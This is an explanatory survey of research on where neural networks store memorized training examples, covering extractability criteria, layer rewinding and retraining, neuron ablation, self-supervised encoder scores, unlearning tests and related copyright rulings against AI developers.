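# Where Memorized Content Is Stored Inside Neural Networks

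## What it means to locate a memorized example in a network

Most of what a neural network learns from examples is general, such as what cats look like or how English sentences tend to continue. But it can also learn details of particular examples. An image classifier can learn the wrong label that somebody attached to one photograph, and a language model can reproduce a paragraph word for word. When The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, it attached a 127-page exhibit in which GPT-4 continued the newspaper's articles verbatim from their opening sentences, as Stanford AI Lab recounts. Researchers call this memorization, and they call the search for the parts of the network responsible for it localization. Because they can't find a memorized paragraph by reading the network's millions or billions of numbers, they change some part of the network and check whether it still produces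 the memorized output.

### The parts of a network

A network converts its input into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to produce its activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations change with the input. A memorized example must therefore be stored in the weights, although many experiments act on the activations.

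A neuron is one unit of a layer's activations. For an input vector *x*, it computes σ(*w*·*x* + *b*), where *w* is the neuron's weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is a nonlinear function. In a convolutional network, a layer slides small filters across an image, and each filter produces a map, called a channel, of where its pattern occurs. Each channel counts as one neuron here.

Language models, and many newer vision models, are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. Each layer reads this vector and adds its output to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for each possible next token.

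Attention heads and feed-forward blocks both add to the residual stream. An attention head scores earlier positions by their relevance to the current one and copies over a weighted mix of their information. A feed-forward block works on each position separately, computing *W*<sub>out</sub> σ(*W*<sub>in</sub> *r*), where *r* is the residual stream. Its hidden units are the transformer's neurons. A neuron's row of *W*<sub>in</sub> determines when it activates, and its column of *W*<sub>out</sub> determines what it adds to the stream.

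Evidence implicates both feed-forward neurons and attention heads in recalling memorized text, which complicates the view that the neurons store the text and the heads only fetch the cue. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that points to both components, and its own results agree.

### What counts as a memorized example

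For images, the usual method is label noise. The researcher deliberately gives some training images wrong labels, such as "truck" for a picture of a dog, and trains the network until it answers with those labels. Nothing general about dogs leads to "truck", so a network that gives this answer has learned something about that one image. Researchers hardly need to train a second network without the example for comparison, because it would have little reason to answer "truck". These cases are artificial, though. Real training sets also contain odd pictures with correct labels, and a network may not handle those in the same way.

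For text, the usual criterion for memorization is extractability. A text is *k*-extractable if the model, given its first *k* tokens (the prefix), generates the next *k* tokens (the suffix) exactly, often with *k* = 32. The model normally generates greedily, taking the most probable token at every step, so the result isn't random.

Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, applied this definition to Pythia, a family of open language models whose training data and intermediate versions are public. They used all the 32-extractable sequences that Stella Biderman and colleagues had found in the training corpus, the Pile.

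The criterion is brittle, since one wrong token disqualifies a text. When Eichin and colleagues sampled from the same list, they could not reproduce about 10 to 20% of the sequences. Only a small fraction of tokens differed, and they suspect minor numerical differences in their hardware and code. Still, they doubt that such a strict test makes a robust definition. The test also ignores partial memorization. Extractability can also overstate memorization, because a model may partly guess a suffix that it never learned.

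For that reason, an extractable text is weaker evidence of memorization than a wrongly labelled image. A stricter test would be whether a model trained without the passage could still produce it. Prashanth and colleagues concede that much of the text they classify might not count as memorized under this counterfactual definition.

### Three kinds of memorized text

Their classification is useful all the same, because extractable texts are a mixed bag. They sort them into three groups by simple rules:

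- Recitation covers any sequence with at least 6 duplicates in the corpus. Software licences, liturgy and web-page boilerplate are typical.
- Reconstruction covers sequences that follow a template with one logical continuation. The rules pick out only repeating sequences ("Go Go Go ...") and incrementing ones, such as a numbered list of rising hexadecimal values.
- Recollection covers everything else, meaning texts that are neither heavily duplicated nor templated.

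The threshold of 6 duplicates comes from the data. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the model, separates memorized from unmemorized text well among rare sequences. The separation is greatest at 6 duplicates and then shrinks, until the two groups have nearly the same perplexity among very common sequences.

Recitation makes up most memorized text at every model size. Recollection grows fastest with model size, from 4.49% of memorized sequences in the 70-million-parameter model to 11.34% in the 12-billion-parameter model. Reconstruction barely grows, which suggests that even the smallest model has mostly learned to continue simple patterns. Much of the recollected text is legal or religious, and Prashanth and colleagues conjecture that the model picks up slight differences in translation or numbering between versions of familiar passages.

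To test whether these groups reflect anything beyond the rules that define them, the researchers trained one statistical model to predict which sequences Pythia memorizes, and then a separate model for each group. The separate models were better calibrated and more accurate overall, though they had low precision on recollection. The effects of the predictors also differed by group. More duplicates raised the odds of memorization for rare texts but hardly mattered beyond the duplication threshold, and rare tokens made texts in the recollection group harder to memorize.

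A second kind of evidence comes from training. Eichin and colleagues estimated, at checkpoints in Pythia's training, how weight updates from other data affect a given memorized sequence. For recited sequences, those updates pushed against the memorized solution from about step 256 until the end. For recollected sequences, the effect stayed close to zero on average. They interpret this to mean that recited text needs repetition to repair constant damage, while recollected text occupies directions in weight space that other training data rarely disturbs. This interpretation locates recollected text in directions rather than neurons. The study used 32 sequences per group, and it simulated the updates because the Pythia releases lack some of the information needed to replay the real ones.

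Localization requires particular care with the reconstruction group. A search for where the model stores "Go Go Go" will probably find its general mechanism for repetition, and removing that would impair far more than the model's recall of one text. Eichin and colleagues left repeating sequences out of their sample.

### Why location matters

The practical reason to locate a memorized example is to delete it. When a model recites someone's phone number, that person will want it removed, and retraining from scratch without that record is expensive. If a few hundred neurons held the number and little else, the developer could change only those. But if the number depends on weights the model also uses for ordinary language, removing it will weaken the model's general ability. Copyright law raises the related question of whether the weights contain a copy of a protected work at all, and in November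 2025 two courts gave opposite answers a week apart.

The first was in London, where Getty Images, which licenses photographs, had sued Stability AI over its image generator Stable Diffusion. In the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*, dated 4 November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith wrote that the model "itself does not store any of those Copyright Works", as quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, and held that the model was not an infringing copy. According to Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the parties had agreed that the weights hold no visual information from the training images, so the judge was hardly deciding a contested scientific question.

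The parties to a Munich case disagreed on that point. GEMA, the German collecting society for music authors, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court ruled on 11 November that memorizing the lyrics inside the model and delivering them to a user are both acts of reproduction.

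OpenAI had argued that its models hold statistical patterns, not specific texts, and that GEMA should identify which parts of the lyrics were stored in the model. Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich* explains that the court rejected this argument. The court found it sufficient that simple requests, such as asking for the lyrics of a named song, produced recognisable text too long and complex to be a coincidence. That standard resembles extractability, but it allows a looser match and a prompt that names the work instead of quoting it. A claimant in GEMA's position therefore does not need to locate the lyrics in the network to win.

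Neither ruling is final:

- OpenAI has appealed, and according to Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026) it says the Munich court misunderstood how the models work. The case tracker entry *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court.
- Getty obtained permission to appeal on 16 December 2025, according to Mondaq's *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. It was due before the Court of Appeal in November 2026, as Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported.

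On 31 July 2026 the Munich court ruled against the music generator Suno, again holding that a stored work is an unlawful copy even when no user sees it, provided a simple open-ended prompt can retrieve all of it. Suno intends to appeal, according to Mondaq's *GEMA v. Suno*.

The EU's Court of Justice may not settle the matter soon. Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026) reports that in the court's first generative AI case, *Like Company v Google*, Advocate General Szpunar called the questions about model training hypothetical. His opinion of 3 November 2026 advises the court but does not bind it.

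### What a claim of location can mean

Researchers who want to remove memorized text from a network have to say what they mean by its location, because people use the word for at least four different claims.

The most common claim is that a part of the network is necessary for producing the memorized output. Researchers usually test this by ablation, which means disabling the part, typically by setting its output to zero. Ablation alone is weak evidence that the example is stored there. Zeroing the whole final layer would remove every memorized output along with all other outputs, and a zero may be so unusual a value that later layers fail for reasons unrelated to memory. Ablation can also miss a true location. If two groups of neurons each hold enough to produce the text, removing only one leaves the output unchanged.

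Restoring old weights is a gentler test of necessity. The researcher resets one layer of the trained network to the weights it had before the network learned the wrong labels, and leaves the other layers unchanged. If the network stops predicting the wrong labels, what that layer learned in the meantime was necessary for predicting them. This test acts directly on the weights, where the memory must be stored. However, the other layers kept changing after that earlier point, so the restored layer may not work well with them.

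A second claim is that a part is sufficient, meaning that it can produce the memorized output when the rest of the network has no cue for it. Researchers often test this with activation patching. They run the model on an unrelated prompt, replace one activation with the corresponding activation from a run on the memorized prefix, and check whether the memorized continuation appears. Patching in the opposite direction, from the unrelated prompt into the run on the memorized prefix, tests whether the part is necessary.

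Stanford AI Lab describes an experiment on the opening of the first Harry Potter book, where the model has to continue a sentence about the Dursleys with "thank you very much". The researchers replaced the model's internal states for this prompt, one at a time, with states from a random prompt. The word "thank" depended on features of the name "Dursley" at layer 9. The word "much" depended only on the "thank" and "very" that the model had just generated.

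Patching shows which activations carry the information on a particular run, but not which weights put it there. For example, an activation in a late layer may carry a memorized word that weights in much earlier layers supplied.

A third claim, that the part is specific to the target example, needs a separate measurement. The researcher ablates the part, then tests the target, other memorized examples, and general ability. Suppose that removing 50 neurons erases one paragraph and also 60 of 100 other memorized paragraphs. Those neurons are necessary for recalling the target, but they seem to support recall in general more than they store that paragraph. Specificity is a matter of degree, and the result depends on which controls the researcher chose and how many.

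Finally, a part of the network may only give access to information that other parts hold, as a library's catalogue helps readers find a book on the shelf. Ablation cannot distinguish access from storage, because the output disappears in both cases. Editing comes closer to separating them. The researcher changes the weights in the supposed location so that the model no longer produces the text, then tries to get the text out by other routes.

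Stanford AI Lab reports testing three unlearning methods, two of which alter only selected weights or neurons, on 90 memorized sequences of at least 50 tokens each. After unlearning, the researchers started the prompts from a different point in the passage or substituted a similar word. The changed prompts produced 10 to 15 more tokens of verbatim text. In one case, the edited model no longer continued Shakespeare's first sonnet from the original prefix, but it completed the lines when the prompt ran a little further into the poem.

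So the edits had blocked one way of retrieving the sonnet but left at least part of it in the weights. The sonnet may still have a specific location, because the methods may have selected the wrong weights or too few of them. We cannot tell from a failed edit whether the search was bad or the memory is spread too widely to remove.

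## Which layers hold memorized labels in classifiers and vision encoders

Researchers have often assumed that an image classifier's early layers learn general features and its late layers memorize the exceptions. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) still describes the evidence for this as significant, and therefore uses the features of an intermediate layer to find mislabelled training images. Much of that evidence comes from two 2021 papers that examined activations layer by layer. Later experiments replaced or retrained the weights of single layers, and mostly did not find that memorization of wrong labels depends on the last layers.

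### The evidence for late layers

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, measured how far into a network an image has to travel before its class is settled. They call this the prediction depth, and they compute it as follows:

1. Record the activations of all training images at a series of points, from the raw input to the final output.
2. At each point, find the 30 training images whose activations lie closest to those of the image in question, and take the commonest label among them. This is a *k*-nearest-neighbour probe, with *k* = 30.
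3. Find the earliest point from which every probe agrees with the network's final answer. That point is the prediction depth.

Baldock and colleagues trained two convolutional networks (ResNet-18 and VGG-16) and a fully connected network on four sets of small images. Prediction depth was low for typical members of a class and high for mislabelled and confusing images. They also trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 40% of the labels randomized. Probes in the earlier layers tended to assign the mislabelled images to their true classes, and the random labels prevailed only in later layers. The same order appears during training, when the network first classifies a mislabelled dog as a dog and later learns the assigned label.

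A probe classifies a dog photo as "truck" only when the layer has placed that photo among images labelled "truck". Prediction depth therefore shows where the wrong label comes to dominate the activations. An earlier layer may already distinguish the photo in some way that leaves its 30 nearest neighbours unchanged. Prediction depth also depends on factors other than memorization. When Baldock and colleagues switched to a loss function and optimizer that do not encourage confident predictions, the network grouped its training images by class only in the last layers.

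Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, studied the shape of the activations at each layer. The activations for images of one class form a cloud of points, called a manifold. A flat boundary can easily separate clouds that are small and lie in few dimensions. The researchers measure how separable the clouds are by manifold capacity, *P*/*N*, where *N* is the number of activation dimensions and *P* is the largest number of clouds that a flat boundary can usually divide into two arbitrary groups.

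They trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, after shuffling some of the labels. They measured the mislabelled images twice, once grouped by the random labels used in training and once by their true labels. At the epoch (pass through the training data) with the best test accuracy, the true-label clouds looked like those of unseen test images at every layer, and capacity for the random labels stayed near its theoretical minimum of 0.04. By the end of training, capacity for the random labels had risen sharply in the last few layers, and capacity for the true labels had fallen there. The early layers had hardly changed and still grouped the mislabelled images by true class. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) cites recent work by Ketha and Ramaswamy, which likewise reports that the internal layers of networks fitted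 to shuffled labels can retain information about the true ones.

Stephenson and colleagues also tested the weights by taking a network trained for 1,000 epochs and resetting one layer at a time to an earlier epoch. Resetting only the last convolutional layer brought test accuracy to more than 90% of the network's best, even though the three fully connected layers after it kept their final weights. This is stronger evidence than the geometry, but it shows only that the layer's final weights had been harming predictions on new images, not that the wrong labels were stored there.

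It remains unclear why late layers would memorize. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* gives a common explanation, that gradients (the signals used to update each weight) shrink on their way back through the network, so the early layers react less to noisy labels. But Stephenson and colleagues measured the gradients in VGG-16 and found that they did not vanish in the early layers, and became small only well after memorization. In their analysis, correctly labelled images of one class share features, so at the start of training their gradients reinforce each other. Images that share only a random label have little in common, so their gradients cancel. This explains why the network learns the true classes first, but not why memorization appears so abruptly as depth increases, which the researchers found surprising and said needs further work.

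### Testing one layer at a time

In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), Maini, Mozer and colleagues tested the belief that late layers hold memorized labels. They gave 10% of the training images a random wrong label, then trained a small convolutional network (ResNet-9), a larger one (ResNet-50) and a small vision transformer (ViT) on CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (photographed house numbers). For ResNet-50 and the ViT, they treated each block of layers as one unit.

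At every epoch, the researchers compared the sizes of the gradients from the clean and mislabelled images in each layer. When a tenth of the data was mislabelled, those images contributed about as much gradient norm as all the clean images together, so each mislabelled image contributed roughly ten times as much as a clean one. The two groups' totals were also similar at noise rates of 5% and 20%, for all the architectures and datasets. In ResNet-9, the mislabelled images contributed only slightly less than the clean ones even when they made up 1% of the data. No layer, including the last, received noticeably more gradient from the mislabelled images than from the clean ones.

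The two gradients also pointed in nearly opposite directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones, stayed below −0.75 in every layer for most of epochs 10 to 30, when ResNet-9 was memorizing the wrong labels. Maini and colleagues take this as a sign that learning the wrong labels works against learning the right ones throughout the network.

However, part of this result follows from arithmetic. The clean and mislabelled gradients add up to the total gradient, which was much smaller than either part in these experiments. Two vectors that nearly cancel must have similar lengths and nearly opposite directions, regardless of where the network stores the labels. The analysis therefore shows that mislabelled images contribute to the gradient in every layer, but it is weak evidence about which layers end up storing their labels.

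**Layer rewinding.** The researchers restored one layer of the trained network to its weights from an earlier epoch, then measured accuracy on the training images. Until about epoch 30 of training, the network had predicted the assigned labels for fewer than 20% of the mislabelled images. Yet rewinding the final layers to before that point had little effect on accuracy on those labels. If the final layers had stored the labels, rewinding should have erased most of them.

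The layers that mattered varied. In ResNet-50, the third block was the most important on CIFAR-10 and the fourth on MNIST. The important layers also tended to be the same for clean and mislabelled images, so rewinding them may simply have damaged the network's general processing.

These findings do not strictly contradict those of Stephenson and colleagues, who rewound a layer of a different network trained on ten times as many classes and measured its accuracy on new images. A rewound network could classify new images more accurately and still give the memorized ones their wrong labels.

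**Layer retraining.** Another weakness of rewinding is that layers learn at different speeds, so a given epoch may be early for one layer and late for another. To avoid this, the researchers reset one layer to its initial weights, froze the others, and retrained the reset layer for up to 20 epochs on clean images only. For most layers, including the last few, the network regained nearly 100% accuracy on the wrong labels as well. It again labeled the dog "truck", although nothing in the retraining data linked that photo to trucks. The information must have come from the other layers, so the retrained layer was redundant for memorization.

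If retraining a layer on clean images fails to restore accuracy on the wrong labels, that does not prove the layer stored them. Many settings of the layer's weights can fit the clean images equally well, but only some work with what the other layers hold about the mislabelled images, and training may reach either kind. When layer 5 of ResNet-9 was retrained on MNIST, accuracy on the wrong labels passed 70% partway through but ended below 10%. The temporary success shows that the other layers held most of the information, which a researcher who checked only the final accuracy would have missed.

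On their project page, Maini and colleagues describe layers 4 and 5 of ResNet-9 as more important for memorization, because every other layer could be retrained to full accuracy on the wrong labels. But their test doesn't establish whether those two layers store the memorized labels. A layer that can be retrained this way may still store them, since another layer may hold a second copy.

The researchers then repeated the experiments on unusual images with correct labels. They used a published consistency score, which estimates how often networks classify an image correctly when it is missing from their training data, and selected the images that scored below 0.5. As before, these few images contributed about as much gradient as all the typical ones, and rewinding pointed to several layers.

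Maini and colleagues retrained each layer of ResNet-9 in turn, using only typical images. For every layer, the network at some point classified the unusual images almost perfectly. General knowledge can't fully explain this, because networks trained without the unusual images get them right less than half the time. Maini and colleagues concluded that the memory of unusual images is more dispersed than that of mislabelled ones. They then searched for individual neurons and concluded that memorized examples depend on a few neurons scattered over many layers.

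### Encoders trained without labels

Many vision models learn without labels, through self-supervised learning. The network, an encoder, learns to turn each image into a list of numbers called a representation, which other programs can use. In one common method, the encoder learns to give similar representations to differently cropped and recoloured versions of the same image. There are no wrong labels to look for, so researchers need another sign of memorization.

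Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders*, use the way an encoder treats altered versions of an image. If it has memorized a photo, it should place two altered versions of that photo closer together than an encoder trained without the photo would. Let *d* be the average distance between the two versions in the encoder under study, and *d*<sub>ref</sub> the distance in a reference encoder whose training data lacked the image. The memorization score is

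(*d*<sub>ref</sub> − *d*) / (*d*<sub>ref</sub> + *d*),

which is 0 when training on the image made no difference and approaches 1 when it made a large one. LayerMem is the average of this score over a set of images, computed from the output of one layer.

Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-9 encoder on CIFAR-10 and found that LayerMem rises steadily with depth:

| Layer | 100 random images | 50 most memorized | 50 least memorized |
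|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.091 | 0.144 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 0.183 | 0.402 | 0.031 |
| 6 | 0.246 | 0.599 | 0.061 |
| 8 | 0.308 | 0.817 | 0.073 |

This result alone is weak evidence for late memorization, because each layer's score includes the effects of all the layers before it. The researchers therefore also calculated how much each layer adds to the previous layer's score. On random images, each convolutional layer added about the same amount, between 0.027 and 0.034. Layer 6 added the most, although layers 7 and 8 have twice as many weights. For the most memorized images, the later layers tended to add more, but the earlier ones still added a good deal.

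The layers also differ in which images they memorize, which a single number for each layer does not show. The 100 most memorized images in layers 1 and 2 overlap by 79%, but those in layers 1 and 8 overlap by only 16%.

In a vision transformer, the same scores can separate the contributions of attention and feed-forward layers. Wang and colleagues trained a small one with 12 blocks on CIFAR-10 to reconstruct hidden parts of each image. Every block added to LayerMem, and the increase grew mostly gradually from 0.018 in the second block to 0.033 in the last. Within each block, the feed-forward part (which they call the fully connected layer) added more than attention did, for example 0.023 against 0.009 in the last block.

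A second score, UnitMem, measures how much more strongly a single neuron responds to one training image than to the others. The researchers average the neuron's activation over ten altered versions of each image. If *a*<sub>max</sub> is the highest of these averages and *a*<sub>rest</sub> is the mean of the others, UnitMem is (*a*<sub>max</sub> − *a*<sub>rest</sub>) / (*a*<sub>max</sub> + *a*<sub>rest</sub>). It is 0 if the neuron responds equally to every image and 1 if only one image activates it.

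Neurons with high scores appeared in all layers of the encoder. Wang and colleagues scored the top 10% of neurons in each layer on the most memorized images, and the average was nearly the same in the first layer (0.507) as in the last (0.522).

Unlike LayerMem, UnitMem has no reference encoder, so a high score might only mean that the neuron detects a rare feature. The researchers tested part of this concern by computing the score on images of cars alone. A neuron that detects wheels would respond to nearly all of them and score low, but some neurons still scored very high. They also fine-tuned the network on a single image, which raised the score of an already selective neuron from 0.754 to 0.826. These checks show that the score responds to individual images, but not that the neuron would have failed to respond to its most activating image if that image had been left out of training.

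Wang and colleagues also trained the same ResNet-9 on CIFAR-100 with correct labels, and compared each neuron's preference for a single image with its preference for a whole class. In the self-supervised encoder, most neurons in every layer preferred single images. In the supervised network, early neurons leaned slightly towards single images, and most late neurons preferred classes. The supervised result is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if late layers stored the exceptions, although a network trained on correct labels has fewer exceptions to store.

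Their test of whether LayerMem identifies the right layers is less convincing. They replaced layers of the CIFAR-10 encoder with the matching layers of an encoder trained on another dataset, and replacing the highest-scoring layers hurt CIFAR-10 classification the most. The test relies on the assumption that memorization helps an encoder generalize, which earlier work by the same group supports. But replacing layers that matter for any other reason would have the same effect.

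### Text classifiers

Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, applied the label-noise experiment to language models. They fine-tuned four pretrained 12-layer transformers (BERT-base, OPT-125m, Pythia-160m and GPT-Neo-125m) on 12 classification tasks with 15% of the labels changed. The tasks ranged from sorting news by topic to deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

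The researchers used four methods to find the layers responsible. For layer retraining, they followed Maini and colleagues but reset the layers to their pretrained weights. For layer swapping, they replaced layers with those of a twin model, fine-tuned on the correct labels with the same random seed. This avoids much of the mismatch that makes rewinding hard to interpret, and the mixed models made errors on only 0.3% of the clean examples. They also looked for the layers whose weights would have to change most to forget the wrong labels. Finally, they trained small classifiers (probes) to tell mislabelled examples from clean ones using a layer's activations.

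Dankers and Titov first tested these methods on models where they knew which layers held the memorized labels. They had let training on the noisy task change only two chosen layers, and they checked whether each method identified those layers. Swapping and retraining were almost always right. For gradients and probing, the top-ranked layer was correct only a little over 60% of the time. Swapping and retraining had an advantage because they replace whole layers, and the researchers had confined the memorization to whole layers.

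In the real models, replacing any single layer erased less than 15% of the wrong labels in most cases. Detailed results for two of the tasks showed that erasing all the wrong labels required replacing 7 to 10 of the 12 layers. Early layers mattered more overall, especially for tasks that call for closer reading, such as sentence entailment. Deeper layers played a larger part in topic classification.

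To see why, the researchers drew a line between the centres of two classes at each layer and tracked where the mislabelled examples fell along it. The examples drifted gradually from their true class towards the assigned one. Replacing the bottom six layers stopped them from crossing to the assigned class in every task, but replacing the top six did so in only a few, because the examples had often moved too far by then.

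These results differ from those in the 2021 image papers partly because the networks had learned different things before they memorized the wrong labels. Stephenson and colleagues started from random weights, and their network learned the true classes first and the exceptions later. Dankers and Titov started from models that already had general language ability. In the entailment task, these models separate the true classes only in late layers, so the early layers contain no clear correct answer for memorization to override, and examples start moving towards their assigned labels early. When a model generalized better, its mislabelled examples crossed over to their assigned labels in later layers, with a correlation of 0.75 across all tasks and models.

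The rule that generalization comes first and memorization second partly holds for text, but how strongly it holds depends on how well the network can do the task in general.

### Why the studies disagree

In late 2023, the review *SoK* found support in several lines of work for the idea that memorization can be localized, but no clear consensus on the specifics. Later experiments explain much of the disagreement.

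Even for the same model and data, the choice of measure affects which layers appear to hold memorized labels. In Dankers and Titov's models, probing implicated deep layers more than swapping and retraining did. Probing tests where activations reveal that an example is mislabelled, while swapping tests which weights the network needs to give the wrong answer. These could differ if an early layer adds a weak signal that a later layer turns into a label. Activations would then point to the later layer, even though replacing the early one would erase the label. Prediction depth, manifold capacity and LayerMem are all based on activations, and all rise or shift towards the end of the network. Most of the experiments that changed the weights found contributions from many layers, and the main exception, the rewound layer of VGG-16, concerned accuracy on new images.

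Architecture and size also affect which layers matter most. Maini and colleagues found different critical layers in their convolutional networks and their transformer. When Dankers and Titov repeated layer swapping on a 24-layer version of OPT, the middle layers mattered most, and the very first ones mattered much less than in the smaller models. The order of the tasks stayed similar, though, which suggests that the task itself also has an effect.

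The weight experiments are the relevant evidence for deleting memorized labels, and they suggest that resetting the last layers is unlikely to remove them.

These experiments measure mislabelled examples as a group, so they don't rule out that each example is stored in a single layer. If each mislabelled sentence were stored in only one of 12 layers, with the sentences spread evenly among them, replacing any one layer would erase about 8% of the wrong labels, which is consistent with the figure of under 15%. Dankers and Titov acknowledge that they did not examine individual examples. For images, the retraining results count against this possibility. If some wrong labels had been stored only in the layer that Maini and colleagues reset, retraining on clean data could not have brought them back, yet for most layers of ResNet-9 nearly all of them returned.

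## How many neurons a memorized image depends on

Even if no single layer stores the wrong labels, each label could depend on a few neurons spread across several layers. Maini and colleagues tested this by switching off neurons one at a time until the network's prediction for a chosen image changed. Mislabelled images required about a third as many removals as clean ones. But a low count can also mean that the original prediction was weak.

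### The greedy search

The search has to avoid a trivial answer. Zeroing a neuron that every image needs would flip the chosen image, but only by wrecking the network. At each step, Maini and colleagues therefore looked for a neuron whose removal would hurt the chosen image and spare the others. They picked the one with the largest value of

∇<sub>θ</sub> [ ℓ(*F*(*x*), *y*) − (1/*n*) Σ<sub>k</sub> ℓ(*F*(*x*<sub>k</sub>), *y*<sub>k</sub>) ]

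Here *x* is the chosen image, *y* is its label in the training data, ℓ is the loss, and the sum runs over a random batch of *n* training images. The gradient ∇<sub>θ</sub> estimates how strongly each part of the network affects the difference between the two losses. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Add random Gaussian noise to the input five times and average the network's five outputs. This average is *F*.
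2. Compute the gradient and pick the top-scoring neuron (a whole channel in a convolutional layer).
3. Set that neuron's activation to zero.
4. Repeat on the damaged network until it no longer predicts *y*.

The noise guards against adversarial effects. Tiny, carefully chosen changes to an image can flip a network's prediction, and a gradient search over neurons could similarly find a combination that flips the prediction only for one exact input. A flip that survives averaging over noisy copies is less likely to be such a fluke. The researchers also averaged each image's neuron count over 30 training runs.

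They applied the search to 1,000 clean and 1,000 mislabelled images in a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels. Flipping the prediction for a mislabelled image took 5.1 neurons on average, compared with 15.7 for a clean one. More than 90% of the mislabelled images needed fewer than 10. These counts are upper limits, because a greedy search picks the neuron that looks best at each step and can miss a smaller set that would also flip the prediction.

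The critical neurons were in several layers, and their distribution across them was similar for clean and mislabelled images. Maini and colleagues took this to mean that some layers may matter more to the model in general.

They also measured accuracy on the rest of the training set after each search. It was about 10% higher when the search had targeted a mislabelled image, which suggests that the neurons behind a wrong label contribute less to predictions on other images. However, those searches had also removed about a third as many neurons, so we would expect less damage anyway. And since nine-tenths of the training images had correct labels, overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether the network still remembered the other wrong labels. The experiment therefore didn't test whether one memorized image can be deleted without deleting others.

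The count detects wrong labels well. Its AUC was 0.89, so a randomly chosen mislabelled image needed fewer removals than a randomly chosen clean one about 89% of the time. Two existing measures, how late the network learns an image and how quickly it forgets the image once training continues without it, reached 0.87 and 0.93. Neither locates anything inside the network, so good detection doesn't show that the count has found where the labels are stored.

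### Fragile or stored

A classifier gives each class a score, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest one. The margin is the logit of the image's assigned label minus the highest logit of any other class. Consider two invented photos of dogs, one labelled "dog" and the other "truck". For each photo, 100 neurons push equally hard towards the assigned label, and the rest of the network pushes the other way:

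| | Mislabelled photo | Clean photo |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons supporting the label | 100 | 100 |
| Support from each | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Total support | 25 | 25 |
| Total opposition | 23.8 | 21.1 |
| Margin | 1.2 | 3.9 |
| Removals needed to flip | 5 | 16 |

Suppose a memorized label, "truck", and a clean prediction, "dog", are each spread equally across a hundred neurons. A search would need to remove only five neurons to flip "truck" but 16 to flip "dog", because the clean prediction has a larger margin. These counts roughly match the averages that Maini and colleagues found, even though neither label in the example is more localized than the other.

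Real mislabelled images seem to have thin margins. Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, give the example of a bird mislabelled as a dog. The image's own gradient updates raise its "dog" logit, while updates from similar, correctly labelled birds raise its "bird" logit. They averaged each image's margin over training on CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels, and most of the images with negative averages were mislabelled. But they stopped training before the network had fully memorized the wrong labels, so these averages don't give the margins of a fully trained network.

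Baldock and colleagues found that trained networks had smaller margins on images with a large prediction depth, a group that includes many mislabelled images. Smaller changes to these images were also enough to change the network's prediction. Averaging over noisy inputs may therefore weaken a memorized prediction before the search has removed any neurons.

Maini and colleagues did not compare mislabelled images with clean images of equal margin, so fragility could account for much of the gap between 5.1 and 15.7. Their retraining experiment gives another reason for doubt, because most layers of ResNet-9 could be retrained individually on clean images without losing the wrong labels. A critical neuron in one of those layers is necessary for the wrong label but holds no information about the mislabelled image, since clean images were enough to rebuild whatever it had contributed.

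Untargeted damage also affects unusual examples most. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) examined pruning, which shrinks a network by deleting parts that seem dispensable, without searching for the neurons behind particular images. Overall accuracy barely changes, but the network gets worse at rare kinds of examples, and people also find the most affected images harder to classify.

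The same question applies to *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, a later study by You, Dai and colleagues (2025). They trained a ResNet-50 on photographs in which most landbirds appear on land and most waterbirds on water. Zeroing up to three channels changed training accuracy on the exceptions, such as landbirds on water, by as much as 11.96 percentage points, compared with at most 2.15 points for the typical birds. They concluded that a few critical neurons memorize the exceptions.

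But the network had fitted the exceptions badly. Its training accuracy was 47.8% on landbirds over water and 69.6% on waterbirds over land, compared with more than 97% on each typical group, so many of the exceptions were probably close to flipping. You et al. chose channels by their gradient on each group of birds and, separately, by the size of their weights. The effects were similar, even though the second method ignores the groups. If large channels matter most for every prediction, disrupting them will flip the weakest predictions first.

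You et al. found that accuracy on new images of the exceptions stayed relatively stable after the removals, which fits their reading. We would expect this if the channels served only the training images, but also if the network was already getting many of the new images wrong (its test accuracy on the two groups was 35.7% and 57.0%) and had fewer weak correct answers to lose.

### Removing neurons at random

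Removing neurons at random avoids the bias of searching for weak points. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) did this in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, using a small fully connected network on MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They use "single direction" to mean the activation of one neuron or of a weighted combination of neurons. They trained copies of each network with different fractions of the labels shuffled, then zeroed more and more neurons in random order and tracked training accuracy.

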